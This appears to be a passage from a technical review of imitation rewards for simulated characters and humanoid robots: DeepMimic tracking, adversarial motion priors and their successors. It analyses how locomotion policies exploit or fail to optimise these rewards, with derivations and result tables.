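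The reward also penalizes departures from the clip that the designers would want. Suppose a character with a flat-ground walking clip has to step onto a raised block. In mid-swing, it bends its hip 0.5 radians and its knee 0.7 radians more than in the clip, moving the foot about 0.2 meters from its recorded place. The pose score drops to 0.23 and the end-effector score to 0.20. After weighting, this reduces the reward by about 0.44 per time step, more than the entire task reward of 0.3. The high step is still worthwhile if it is brief and prevents a fall or lets the character keep advancing, but the penalty favors lifting the foot as little as possible.

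Atlas learned to climb irregular stairs by imitating a clip of walking on flat ground, but its gait was awkward, and Peng and colleagues suspected that the clip partly caused this. Other adaptations worked better. A character given only a clip of walking forward learned to turn along a winding beam, and one given a clip of landing on flat ground learned to jump down from a two-meter ledge.

The alternative is to supply a clip for each situation, which requires a way to choose among them. DeepMimic can score the character against several clips and use the best match. With five clips of walking and turning, the policy followed the forward walk when its target direction was steady and switched toward the turning clips when the direction changed. But when the clips were very different, such as a frontflip and a sideflip, the policy could learn some of them and ignore the rest.

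Luo and colleagues generate the reference as the robot moves. A second network, the planner, is trained on the same recordings. It converts a commanded speed, direction and style into 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of motion, and can replan every tenth of a second. In simulated tests at speeds up to 5 meters per second, the G1 stayed up in 197 of 200 runs, compared with 86 when it used OpenHomie, a controller trained specifically for locomotion. The planner removes the need to pick clips by hand, but the motions it can generate still depend on the recordings. Luo and colleagues had filtered out stair climbing as infeasible for the robot, so neither the planner nor the tracker had examples of it.

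## Adversarial motion priors

Tracking requires a clock, a planner or a person to set the reference pose at each moment. An adversarial motion prior (AMP) removes that requirement. Its discriminator learns to distinguish short pieces of the policy's motion from the recordings, and the style reward increases as the two become harder to tell apart. The policy can use any part of any clip, in whatever order suits the task.

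### From actions to transitions

Peng and colleagues started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method that Ho and Ermon published in 2016. GAIL needs demonstrations that include the demonstrator's state $s$ and action $a$ at every step. Its discriminator $D(s,a)$ has outputs between 0 and 1, and learns to output values near 1 for the demonstrations and near 0 for the policy by minimizing

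$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

The policy's reward is $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$, the same form as in ADD.

Motion capture contains poses but no actions, so the AMP discriminator $D(s,s')$ takes a transition from state $s$ to the state $s'$ one policy step (1/30 of a second) later. Two policies that produce the same motion with different torques therefore earn the same style reward. Some recorded transitions may be physically impossible for the character's body, in which case no policy can match the data exactly. Peng and colleagues found that the discriminator still gave useful guidance.

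The discriminator receives only part of the state, namely the linear and angular velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. The pelvis velocities and the hand and foot positions are relative to the character's position and heading, so they don't depend on where the character is or which way it faces. The inputs don't include torques or contact forces. They also don't include the goal of the task, so the same unlabeled recordings can serve many tasks.

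Explicit velocity inputs mattered for some motions, even though two consecutive poses already imply a velocity. Without the velocity inputs, a character that should have learned to roll held a fixed pose on the ground.

### The loss and the gradient penalty

GAIL's discriminator ends in a sigmoid function, which flattens out near 0 and 1, so the gradients there almost vanish. Peng and colleagues replaced its loss with a least-squares problem, in which the target is 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the policy's. Writing $\phi$ for the features of a transition, the discriminator minimizes

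$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(D(\phi) - 1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[(D(\phi) + 1)^2\big] + \frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\|\nabla_\phi D(\phi)\|^2\big]$$

The last term is the gradient penalty, with $w = 10$. Without it, the discriminator's output can slope upward in some direction even at a recorded transition. The policy can then gain reward by overshooting the recorded motion in that direction, which makes training oscillate. The penalty flattens the output around the recordings. Like ADD's slope penalty, it should also let nearly correct motion earn some reward.

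When Peng and colleagues removed the penalty, performance fluctuated widely during training, many skills took longer to learn, and the final motions had visible artifacts. Removing the velocity inputs, the other component they tested, did less harm.

The style reward is

$$r^S = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D(\phi) - 1)^2\big]$$

The style reward equals 1 when $D = 1$, 0.75 when $D = 0$, and 0 when $D = -1$ or lower. Raising $D$ from −1 to 0 adds three times as much reward as raising it from 0 to 1.

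### The training loop

At the start of each iteration, the current policy controls the character for 4,096 time steps. As in DeepMimic, episodes start at random points in the clips, and in most tasks they end if the character falls. At each step, the discriminator scores the transition, and the total reward is the sum of the style and task rewards, each weighted by 0.5.

The new transitions go into a replay buffer that holds 100,000 transitions, about 24 iterations' worth. The discriminator then trains on equal-sized batches from the recordings and the buffer, and PPO updates the policy from the newest data. The buffer keeps the discriminator from overfitting to the policy's latest behavior. Training a policy took 100 to 300 million time steps, or 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

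### What a perfect imitator earns

A short calculation shows what this reward encourages. Let $m$ be the density of a transition in the recordings and $p$ its density under the policy. Leave out the gradient penalty and the buffer, and suppose that the discriminator can choose the best output for every transition separately. It then minimizes

$$m\,(D - 1)^2 + p\,(D + 1)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

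$$D^* = \frac{m - p}{m + p}$$

and substituting this into the style reward gives

$$r^S = 1 - \left(\frac{p}{m + p}\right)^2$$

| How often the policy makes the transition | $D^*$ | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often as in the data | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| As often as in the data | 0 | 0.75 |
| Twice as often | −0.33 | 0.56 |
| Nine times as often | −0.80 | 0.19 |
| Never in the data | −1 | 0 |

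A policy that imitates the data perfectly receives a reward of 0.75 at every step, because the discriminator's best output is then 0 everywhere, while a policy whose motion lies wholly outside the data receives 0.

The reward for a transition depends on how often the policy makes it, as well as on whether people make it. Suppose a policy reproduces half of the recorded transitions perfectly and never makes the others. Its transitions then occur twice as often as they do in the data, so it earns 0.56 per step, while the missing ones would earn close to 1. Averaged over the policy's own motion, the reward can't exceed 0.75 against the best discriminator, and only a perfect match to the data reaches that value. In principle, this encourages the policy to use the whole dataset, but Peng and colleagues found that policies trained on large datasets tended to imitate only a few of the behaviors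 in them.

The calculation also indicates how well the style reward protects against degenerate gaits. With equal weights, a degenerate gait that never appears in the recordings receives at most 0.75 less style reward per step than a perfect imitator. Its total reward is still higher if it receives over 0.75 more task reward per step. When the task reward runs from 0 to 1, this can happen only if the natural gait receives less than 0.25 task reward per step, for example because the recordings contain nothing fast enough for the commanded speed.

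Some later work keeps GAIL's original loss. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AMP with that loss. The same derivation then gives a reward of $\log(1 + m/p)$, which is about 0.69 for a perfect imitator and again 0 outside the data, but has no upper limit. A transition that the policy makes a hundred times less often than it occurs in the data would get a reward of 4.6, compared with just under 1 in the least-squares version.

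### Accuracy compared with tracking

Peng and colleagues tested how closely AMP can imitate a motion clip by training policies on single clips with no task reward and comparing them with DeepMimic's tracking method. Because AMP doesn't synchronize the policy's motion with the clip, they aligned the two with dynamic time warping before measuring the average pose error. They averaged each result over three training runs.

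| Motion | Tracking error (m) | AMP error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human walk | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Human jog | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| Human run | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Dog trot | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| Tyrannosaur walk | 0.069 | 0.096 |
| Spin | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| Sideflip | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Frontflip | 0.278 | 0.425 |

Tracking had lower error than AMP in 18 of the 20 motions tested, all but the spin and the sideflip, and generally learned faster. For most ordinary gaits the difference was one to five centimeters per joint, which would often be hard to notice. The exception in the table is the frontflip, where the AMP character shuffled forward instead of flipping. Trackers address this problem by ending such episodes early, which AMP can't do because it has no target pose.

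The alignment hides timing errors, so the comparison somewhat favors AMP. But it also tests AMP on a task better suited to tracking. Peng and colleagues designed AMP for large, unsorted collections of motion clips, and their largest had 56 clips from eight performers. A humanoid trained on this collection walked at about 1 meter per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at about 4.5, with no planner to choose the gait. When the team added clips of getting up from the ground, the humanoid also learned to tuck into a roll as it fell forward, which no clip showed.

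AMP can combine movements in sequence more easily than simultaneously. A character trained on separate clips of walking and punching learned to walk up to a target and punch it, and most of the transitions could come from one clip or the other. Walking while waving is harder because the discriminator's input covers the whole body, and no recorded transition combined the two movements. A character trained on separate walking and waving clips did both at once, but it could move unnaturally when the task required it to hold its hand high.

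### Learning the prior before the policy

The AMP discriminator changes throughout training, which can make it a poor guide. At first, the policy's flailing looks nothing like the recordings, and the discriminator may quickly learn to separate them perfectly. Every transition then earns about the same reward. Diwan (2024), in the master's thesis *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, points out that if the reward is a constant $c$, the expected policy gradient is

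$$c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big] = 0$$

so the policy has no direction in which to improve. If there is also a task reward, it alone determines what the policy learns during this period.

Later in training, the discriminator separates the recordings from the policy's recent motion, but its output for other motions can be arbitrary. A policy that tries a new motion may therefore get a misleading reward, and the same transition may earn a high reward in one iteration and a low one in the next. Diwan shows an AMP policy for a mummy-style walk getting markedly worse after 16 million time steps, although it eventually learned the task.

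*NEAR* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward before the policy, without using the policy's motion. It adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to recorded transitions and trains a network so that its output increases toward the original transition. This output is the reward, and it is higher for transitions closer to the recordings.

The network learns only where noisy copies of the recordings fall, so the amount of noise matters. With a lot of noise, the reward gives useful guidance even far from the recordings, where an untrained policy starts, but it blurs fine differences. With little noise, the reward is precise but reliable only near them. Diwan and colleagues therefore start with the most noise, reduce it when the policy's return rises by a set percentage, and increase it again when the return falls by a set percentage.

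The comparison of NEAR with AMP covers six kinds of motion, with five training runs for each. Its pose errors are on a different scale from those of Peng and colleagues. Smoothness is measured by spectral arc length, and the best value is the one closest to the recording's.

| Motion | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Smoothness, NEAR | Smoothness, AMP | Smoothness, recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
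| Walk (74 clips) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −7.5 | −8.8 | −5.4 |
| Run (26 clips) | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.2 | −9.7 | −3.8 |
| Mummy walk (1 clip) | 0.66 | 0.41 | −4.7 | −13.8 | −4.7 |
| Spin kick (1 clip) | 0.78 | 0.58 | −5.6 | −3.2 | −3.4 |

The methods were about equally accurate for ordinary walking and running, and NEAR came closer to the smoothness of the recordings in four of the six motions. NEAR did worse on single clips. Diwan and colleagues suggest that estimating the whole distribution of a motion takes more data than classifying examples.

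The evidence that NEAR is more stable is mixed. Its final pose error varied more between runs than AMP's on five of the six motions, and its return often dropped when the noise level changed. The reward isn't entirely fixed either, because the method changes the noise level and also measures each reward against the policy's recent average. Changing the noise level made no significant difference in walking or running, so a single fixed level might be enough for locomotion.

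Replacing the discriminator with a fixed reward for closeness to the recordings also changes which policy is best. In the calculation above, AMP's reward for a transition falls as the policy repeats it more often. The fixed reward doesn't fall, so in principle a policy does best by staying near the most typical transitions and ignoring the rest of the data. The fixed reward also can't adjust if the policy finds an odd movement that scores well by mistake, but a discriminator that keeps training can learn to reject it.

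### Reusable priors

Peng and colleagues hoped to reuse a trained motion prior for new tasks because it doesn't depend on the goal. However, they warned that the discriminator trains against one policy as that policy learns one task. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that adversarial priors, with few exceptions, need retraining for every new controller, which requires keeping the motion data.

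Their score-matching motion prior (SMP) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. It trains once on recorded motion and then stays frozen. To score the policy's motion, the method adds random noise and asks the network to predict that noise. The prediction should be accurate for motion like the recordings and poor for unfamiliar motion. Mo and colleagues give the reward as

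$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\kappa}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \frac{e_k}{\mu_k}\right)$$

where $e_k$ is the prediction error at noise level $k$, $\mu_k$ is a running average of that error, $K$ is a set of three noise levels and $\kappa$ sets the scale. Unlike NEAR, SMP uses several noise levels at once, so it needs no schedule for switching between them.

Mu and colleagues trained one prior on 100 styles of movement and derived 100 style-specific priors from it without further training or access to the original data. They report motion quality comparable to the best adversarial methods. Mo and colleagues compared SMP and AMP policies on five humanoid tasks, and the SMP policies earned higher task returns on four. On the task of following a commanded direction and speed, SMP earned 496 and AMP earned 299. The two priors had separate settings, and the experiments didn't measure motion quality, so they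 don't show which prior gives the better gait.

### Forces and momentum instead of poses

A walker can have ordinary joint angles and still hit the ground too hard or be about to tip over. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces an adversarial dynamics prior that keeps AMP's least-squares loss and reward form but changes what the discriminator observes. It replaces the joint features with the center-of-mass velocity, the body's angular momentum, the force on each foot, and whether each foot is touching the ground. The discriminator also receives the commanded velocity and the current error in following it. Each input covers eight time steps instead of AMP's two.

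Video and ordinary motion capture don't measure these forces. Lee and colleagues instead computed reference trajectories for walking, running, turning and stepping sideways, using a simplified model that treats the robot as one rigid mass pushed by its feet. They converted the same trajectories into full-body poses for an AMP baseline.

They then tested a simulated Unitree G1 by suddenly changing its velocity by 3 meters per second in one of four directions:

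| Training method | Stayed up | Recovery time (s) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference data | 5.5% | 10.52 | 2.89 |
| Direct reward for matching the dynamics features | 14.1% | 9.73 | 2.68 |
| AMP | 73.4% | 4.76 | 1.30 |
| ADP | 91.4% | 2.48 | 0.84 |

Compared with AMP, ADP shortened recovery by 47.9 percent and reduced the velocity error by 35.4 percent. These gains partly reflect the difference in falls, because each fall added a fixed penalty to both averages. Lee and colleagues also report that ADP withstood a 16.7 percent stronger push at a success rate of at least 80 percent, a difference of one step in the coarse series of pushes they tested.

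The choice of features had a large effect. Without the contact indicators, the success rate fell to 30.5 percent, and without angular momentum to 45.3 percent. Removing the contact forces reduced it only to 82.0 percent. Window length mattered just as much, with success rates of 28.1 percent for one time step, 49.2 for four, 91.4 for eight and 33.6 for sixteen. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop at sixteen to the larger input and to differences in timing between the simplified model and the full robot. The sharp peak at eight suggests that window length would need to be tuned again for another robot.

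These features should make some degenerate gaits easier to detect. When a foot taps the ground rapidly, its contact state changes several times within a window, while the leg's joint angles may barely change. But the experiments tested recovery from pushes, not naturalness, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ADP doesn't enforce natural joint motion. A robot could hold its arms or bend its knees strangely as long as its momentum and foot forces looked right. The team also didn't compare ADP with AMP trained on good human recordings, and the hardware trials were only demonstrations.

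### Priors that depend on the task

AMP weights its recordings the same way for every task. Suppose that 90 percent of the recorded transitions are walking and 10 percent are running, and that a task with distant targets requires the policy to run 80 percent of the time. By the formula above, the best discriminator would give running a style reward of 0.21 and walking 0.97, even if the policy ran exactly like the people in the recordings. The reward would push the policy to walk because the dataset contains more walking.

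Mo and colleagues correct for this with context-aware motion priors (CMP). The context $c$ is whatever describes the immediate task, such as the position of a target. A network learns a relevance score $R(c,x)$ for each context and motion clip $x$, and turns it into a weight:

$$w(c,x) = \frac{\exp(\alpha R(c,x))}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\exp(\alpha R(c,x'))\big]}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how strongly relevance counts and the average runs over the recorded clips. A clip with a weight of 8 counts as if the dataset contained eight copies of it. In the example, a weight of 8 for running and about 0.22 for walking would make the data match what the task requires. The method uses these weights to train a small network that adds a context-dependent correction to the original discriminator's output.

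The relevance network learns without task labels on the clips, using moments when the policy did better than expected and treating the motion at those moments as suited to the context. A second loss term keeps the network focused on recorded motions, since the policy's successful movements may look nothing like them.

In simulation, CMP had a higher average return than AMP on all five tasks, for example 467 versus 408 for reaching a target and 480 versus 299 for following a commanded direction and speed. Its gains over SMP were smaller. When Mo and colleagues repeated every walking clip 100 times to unbalance the dataset for the target-reaching task, AMP's return fell by 11.5 percent and CMP's by 2.8 percent.

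The relevance weights explain only part of the improvement. With randomly shuffled weights in a ball-dribbling task, the policy learned more slowly but still earned a return of 453, compared with 456 for the full method and 319 for AMP. Most of the gain in that task therefore came from giving the discriminator the context. The correct weights mattered more in a task that involved dodging thrown balls, where the return was 458 with the full method and 434 with shuffled weights, though the latter varied widely between runs.

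CMP also weakens the separation between task and style. The relevance score depends on which motions led to high reward, so the style reward favors clips that help with the task. This may simply select the appropriate gait, but it could also reduce the penalty for odd motion that scores well on the task. Mo and colleagues didn't measure motion quality directly, so it's unclear from their higher returns which of these happened.

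## How policies exploit tracking rewards and style discriminators

Tracking rewards and style rewards are proxies for natural movement, so a policy can exploit them just as it can exploit a reward for speed. But a policy may also move strangely because training failed to find the natural movement, even though that movement would have scored higher. Better exploration may be enough to fix this, whereas fixing an exploit requires changing the reward or its data.

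### Exploitation and failed optimization

One way to distinguish reward exploitation from failed optimization is to compare returns. Let $R(B)$ be the return of the odd behavior and $R(N)$ that of the intended one, both under the training reward. If $R(B) \ge R(N)$, the policy has exploited the reward. If $R(B) < R(N)$, the return is correctly higher for the intended behavior, and the optimization failed.

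By this test, the DeepMimic characters that mimed a backflip on the ground or made a small backward hop instead are cases of failed optimization. The hop was close to being an exploit, though, because it scored 0.730 and the full method scored 0.791. A task reward that favored the hop by more than 0.061 on the same scale would have made it the higher-scoring behavior.

AMP's front flip looks like another failed search. The character shuffles forward instead of flipping, which Peng and colleagues describe as a local optimum that avoids falling. The pose error varied little across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.010 meters, which suggests that they all ended in much the same way. The style reward is never negative and a fall normally ends the episode, so a character gains by staying up even if it moves badly.

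Suppose shuffling earns 0.2 per step, an early attempt at a flip earns 0.6 per step for 20 steps before a fall, and repeated successful flips earn 0.6 per step indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, these invented figures give returns of about 20, 11 and 60. Successful flipping gives the highest return, but a policy that improves in small steps would first have to accept a lower return than it gets from shuffling.

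The test is harder to apply to AMP because the discriminator changes during training. Researchers would have to save a copy of the discriminator and use it to score both the odd motion and a good imitation. Without these scores, they have only indirect evidence, such as whether changing the discriminator's inputs removes the fault.

### Faults outside the discriminator's inputs

If two movements produce the same inputs, a discriminator gives them the same score, however long it trains. AMP came close to this when a character whose discriminator had no velocity inputs held a fixed pose instead of rolling. At 30 steps a second, a joint turning at 1 radian per second moves only 0.033 radians between poses, while an explicit velocity input would be 1 higher than for a still joint. The gradient penalty also discourages the discriminator from responding sharply to small differences near the recordings.

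Rolling requires contact with the ground, so Peng and colleagues had switched off the rule that ends an episode when the body touches it. Lying still therefore carried no extra penalty in that experiment. This case is probably exploitation, because velocity inputs reduced the fault without a change to the learning algorithm. But the inputs could also have made rolling easier to learn, and only a comparison of returns could show which explanation is right.

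Other faults depend on the robot's surroundings. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, trained a G1 humanoid with a depth camera and a motion prior to cross stairs, gaps and platforms. They explain that learned policies tend to take short steps and place their feet on terrain edges. This saves effort and works in simulation, where contact physics is simplified, but real feet slip. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for foot contact near edges and compared policies with and without it:

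| Terrain | Edge penalty | Share of foot supported | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep gap | No | 0.21 | 99.94% | 3 of 10 |
| Deep gap | Yes | 0.84 | 100% | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs down | No | 0.50 | 99.82% | 6 of 10 |
| Stairs down | Yes | 0.67 | 99.95% | 10 of 10 |

Both versions included the motion prior. A discriminator that receives only the body's own motion, as in standard AMP, gives the same step the same score on the edge of a stair as in the middle. Here the policy exploits the simulator rather than the style reward, and the prior does little to prevent it. Zhu and colleagues also warn that random speed commands can lead a robot to spin in place instead of crossing an obstacle. To address this, they changed the task by directing the robot toward reachable flat ground.

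A discriminator without contact inputs could also miss foot sliding. Careless retargeting can put sliding into the recordings, which the discriminator then learns to treat as correct. Zhu and colleagues kept a penalty on foot speed during ground contact alongside the style reward. This suggests they did not rely on the prior to prevent sliding, but it doesn't show how much the feet would have slid without the penalty.

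There is better evidence for rough motion. Diwan and colleagues measured the speed and jerk of the pelvis in policies trained on a learned style reward alone:

| Motion | Quantity | AMP | NEAR | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Speed (m/s) | 1.87 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Walk | Jerk (m/s³) | 736 | 361 | 130 |
| Run | Speed (m/s) | 3.79 | 3.52 | 3.55 |
| Run | Jerk (m/s³) | 1,560 | 1,298 | 514 |

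In walking, the two methods had the same pose error, but AMP's jerk was almost six times that of the recordings. Some of this comes from AMP's higher speed, since playing the same walk 43 percent faster would multiply jerk by about 2.9. Speed does not explain the remaining factor of about two.

AMP's standard inputs include pelvis velocity but not acceleration or jerk, so a missing input could explain the extra roughness but not the excess speed. The excess speed looks more like imperfect optimization. Diwan and colleagues measured the 20 highest-reward trajectories, so the motion was rough even when the policies scored well.

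### Odd sequences made of ordinary steps

A standard AMP discriminator scores one transition at a time, so a policy could combine natural transitions into an unnatural sequence. Diwan and colleagues found that policies tended to settle into locally optimal behavior when the data contained the same transitions in both directions. A swinging arm, for example, moves from pose A to pose B and later from B to A. If the discriminator's inputs were positions alone, a policy could rock between two neighboring poses, and each transition would match a recorded one. Velocity inputs make this harder because the recorded arm reverses only at the ends of its swing.

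Whether rocking earns much reward depends on the kind of prior. Suppose a clip has 60 equally common transitions and the policy uses only two of them. Each then occurs 30 times as often as in the data, and an ideal AMP discriminator would give it a style reward of

$$1 - \left(\frac{30}{31}\right)^2 \approx 0.06$$

compared with 0.75 for a perfect imitation. A fixed reward for closeness to the recordings would stay high however often the policy repeated them. The same rocking would therefore be a failure of optimization under AMP and an exploit under the fixed reward.

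A limp could arise in a similar way. If the recordings include people with short strides and people with long ones, a policy might take short steps with the left leg and long steps with the right, and most of its transitions would resemble one healthy walk or the other.

*ASE* (2022) reports a related fault in a learned action space, where a high-level policy sends skill codes to a low-level controller trained against a discriminator. The character could jitter when the codes changed drastically from one step to the next, even though each code by itself produced natural movement.

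### Mode collapse and blended gaits

Mode collapse means that a policy imitates only a few of the recorded behaviors. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes it as convergence to a narrow set of trajectories that reliably fool the discriminator, which would make it an exploit. The formula for an ideal discriminator points the other way. If the recordings contain $K$ equally common behaviors and the policy reproduces one of them perfectly, its style reward per step is

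$$1 - \left(\frac{K}{K+1}\right)^2$$

| Behaviors in the recordings | Style reward for imitating only one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.17 |

Collapse should therefore lower the policy's style reward. But the policy can raise that reward only by producing a recognizable version of another behavior, and small changes to a walk don't lead to a roll. Peng and colleagues add that the ignored behaviors may be better for the task, in which case collapse lowers task reward too. Collapse in AMP therefore looks mainly like an optimization failure. However, a real discriminator may estimate frequencies poorly, which would weaken the penalty for repetition and make collapse more like an exploit.

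When DeepMimic rewards a policy for its best match among several clips, the policy can collapse to imitating only one of them without losing any reward.

Blended gaits are harder to classify as exploits. When Zhu and colleagues trained walking and running together, the robot walked fast with long strides instead of running. A standard AMP discriminator doesn't receive the commanded speed, so it can't penalize walking only when the robot should be running. The policy might have received the full speed reward and a fair style reward for this walk, which would make it an exploit. The walk might also have been a local optimum, because lengthening the stride is a small change, while running requires a flight phase.

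Zhu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of training a single policy for both gaits to mode collapse. They trained a separate policy for each gait on different recordings, so the robot has to stop and stand before it switches policies. *T-GMP* describes styles merging in a similar way when several sets of recordings cover the same task.

A discriminator can also penalize useful movement because the recordings lack it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, used AMP for walking, goose-stepping and stair climbing but not for running or jumping. They argue that these last two gaits need larger joint movements than the available human data may contain, and that the prior would discourage those movements. Without the prior, running and jumping relied more on hand-written reward terms. The jumping reward, for example, needed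 a penalty to prevent small, spurious hops.

### Richer inputs and flatter rewards

Giving the discriminator more inputs can close particular gaps, as velocities did for the roll. But the recordings must contain the same quantities, and ordinary motion capture doesn't measure contact forces. Each new input also gives the discriminator another way to distinguish the recordings from simulated motion by something other than naturalness. For example, if retargeting left the pelvis slightly too high for the feet to reach the ground, the discriminator could learn to rely on pelvis height, and every physically possible gait would then score badly.

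Longer windows make odd sequences easier to detect. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses sequences of five steps, and Zhu and colleagues also replaced single transitions with short sequences. At AMP's original rate of 30 steps a second, five states span about 0.13 seconds. That is long enough to reveal rocking at every step, but too short to compare the two halves of a one-second stride, so an uneven gait could still go undetected. Longer windows can also hurt performance. The dynamics-based prior of Lee and colleagues recovered from pushes far less often with sixteen steps than with eight.

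The gradient penalty makes the discriminator tolerant of small errors near the recordings, which could help a fine tremor as much as a nearly correct step. Diwan and colleagues used a gradient penalty in the AMP baseline that produced the jerky walk, so the penalty does not ensure smooth motion.

### Ending episodes early

A policy can also exploit the rule that ends an episode. Peng and van de Panne suspected that their torque-driven dog's jitter kept the fall detector from triggering. This would be an exploit even if the tracking reward ranked every pose correctly.

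Trackers can use the stricter rule that ends an episode when the pose strays too far from the reference, but the policy also must not control the clock that selects the target pose. DeepMimic's clock advances at a fixed rate. If the policy could control the clock, it might stop it at an easy pose and collect reward for holding that pose.

### Separate discriminators

Separate discriminators address collapse and blending. *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each set of recordings its own discriminator and replay buffer, and the style command determines which discriminator supplies the reward. If the command is to run, the policy's motion has to resemble recordings of running, so a fast walk should score badly. A skill without recordings can train on the task reward alone.

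*Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) uses a single discriminator that also receives a code for walking, running or jumping. *T-GMP* supplies a local height map instead, so the expected style can change with the terrain. As *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* points out, these labels confine mode collapse to within each class. For example, a policy could still learn just one of ten recorded ways to run.

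Most of these methods require someone to sort or label the clips, and transitions between skills remain difficult. *SkillX* (2026), a paper on humanoid soccer, trains one discriminator per skill and leaves out motion segments that span a change of command, because they mix two behaviors. During a gradual transition, the policy receives a blend of the two skills' style rewards, although neither discriminator was trained on the mixed motion. Odd movement might therefore go unpenalized during these transitions.

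*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) selects the discriminator based on the command and the robot's state, including its orientation, so the finished robot doesn't need a mode selector. But the policy influences the robot's orientation, so in principle it could make the robot lean far enough to activate the recovery discriminator if that discriminator gave more reward.

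*ASE* encourages variety without labeled clips. During training, the low-level policy receives random skill codes $z$, and an encoder $q$ learns to infer the code from each transition. The reward is

$$r = -\log\big(1 - D(s,s')\big) + \beta \log q(z|s,s')$$

where $\beta$ is a weight. The second term is larger when the motion reveals the code, so a policy that moves the same way for every code loses reward. A further loss term encourages different codes to produce different actions. A policy could still satisfy the encoder with minor differences, such as a different arm position for each code, and leave much of the dataset unused.

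### Moving and frozen priors

Any learned reward will score some unnatural transitions too highly. If an AMP discriminator outputs 0.5 for a twitch that never occurs in the recordings, the style reward is 0.94. That is more than the 0.75 a perfect imitator receives from an ideal discriminator, so training makes the twitch more common. If the discriminator is frozen, its score for the twitch never changes.

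If the discriminator keeps training, every twitch becomes another example with a target of −1. When half of the policy's transitions are twitches, they fill about 2 percent of AMP's replay buffer after one iteration and half of it after about 24. As the discriminator's output for the twitch falls toward −1, the reward falls toward 0. Further training helps the discriminator correct only errors it can detect from its inputs, so it can't make up for a missing contact sensor or terrain map.

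The drawback is that the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. The critic's estimates of future reward are partly out of date, and a policy update that raised the reward under the previous discriminator may not do so under the next one. Diwan and colleagues illustrated this with an agent learning to follow an L-shaped path to a target. AMP's rewards for the same set of possible moves from one position changed during training, while those from a fixed NEAR model stayed constant. An old exploit could also return after its examples leave the replay buffer.

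*ASE* gives the most direct report of policies exploiting frozen discriminators, attributing to earlier work the observation that policies trained against a fixed discriminator often moved unnaturally because they exploited its idiosyncrasies. *ASE* still uses a frozen discriminator to train its high-level policy, partly to reduce the jitter from changing codes. It reports that this exploitation largely disappeared because the low-level controller restricted the character's movements. The protection therefore came from the action space as well as the reward.

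NEAR and SMP train on noisy recordings instead of a policy's motion, so they should give useful scores over a wider range of movement than a frozen discriminator. Mu and colleagues explain that adding noise to an unfamiliar motion moves it into a region where the network's estimates are more reliable.

This should leave fewer gaps, but any gap in a frozen prior remains throughout training. Mu and colleagues report motion quality comparable to that of the best adversarial methods, which suggests that such gaps did little visible harm in their tests. They also note that earlier controllers trained with frozen image or video models often followed text instructions but moved unnaturally. Those controllers may have exploited the frozen models, or the models may have been poor measures of natural movement.

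*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, basing the reward on optimal transport, which measures how far one set of samples must move to match another. It refits the reward during training to the current policy and the demonstrations. This distance can still distinguish bad motion from worse motion when a discriminator would separate both perfectly from the recordings. Refitting can correct errors in the reward, but the policy again has to learn from a changing reward.

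## What the remedies remove and what they cost in task performance

A style reward with gaps can still remove a severe degenerate gait without making speed tracking much worse. The clearest evidence comes from Escontrela and colleagues, who trained a simulated Unitree A1 robot dog with three rewards and compared its speed and energy use.

### Three rewards on one robot dog

All three rewards included a term for matching a commanded velocity, and the first had no other terms. The second added 13 hand-designed style terms from earlier work by Rudin and colleagues, including penalties on torque, joint acceleration, body tilt, collisions and hard foot contacts, and a reward for long steps. The third replaced those style terms with an AMP style reward based on 4.5 seconds of motion from a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place.

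| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reached, no style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Speed reached, hand-designed style | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed reached, AMP | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Cost of transport, no style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport, hand-designed style | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, AMP | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

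The policy without a style reward tracked speed best, with an average error of about 0.02 meters per second, and it did so by vibrating its feet against the ground. The other two policies each had an average error of about 0.06 meters per second. The policy with the hand-designed reward moved slightly too fast, and the AMP policy moved slightly too slow.

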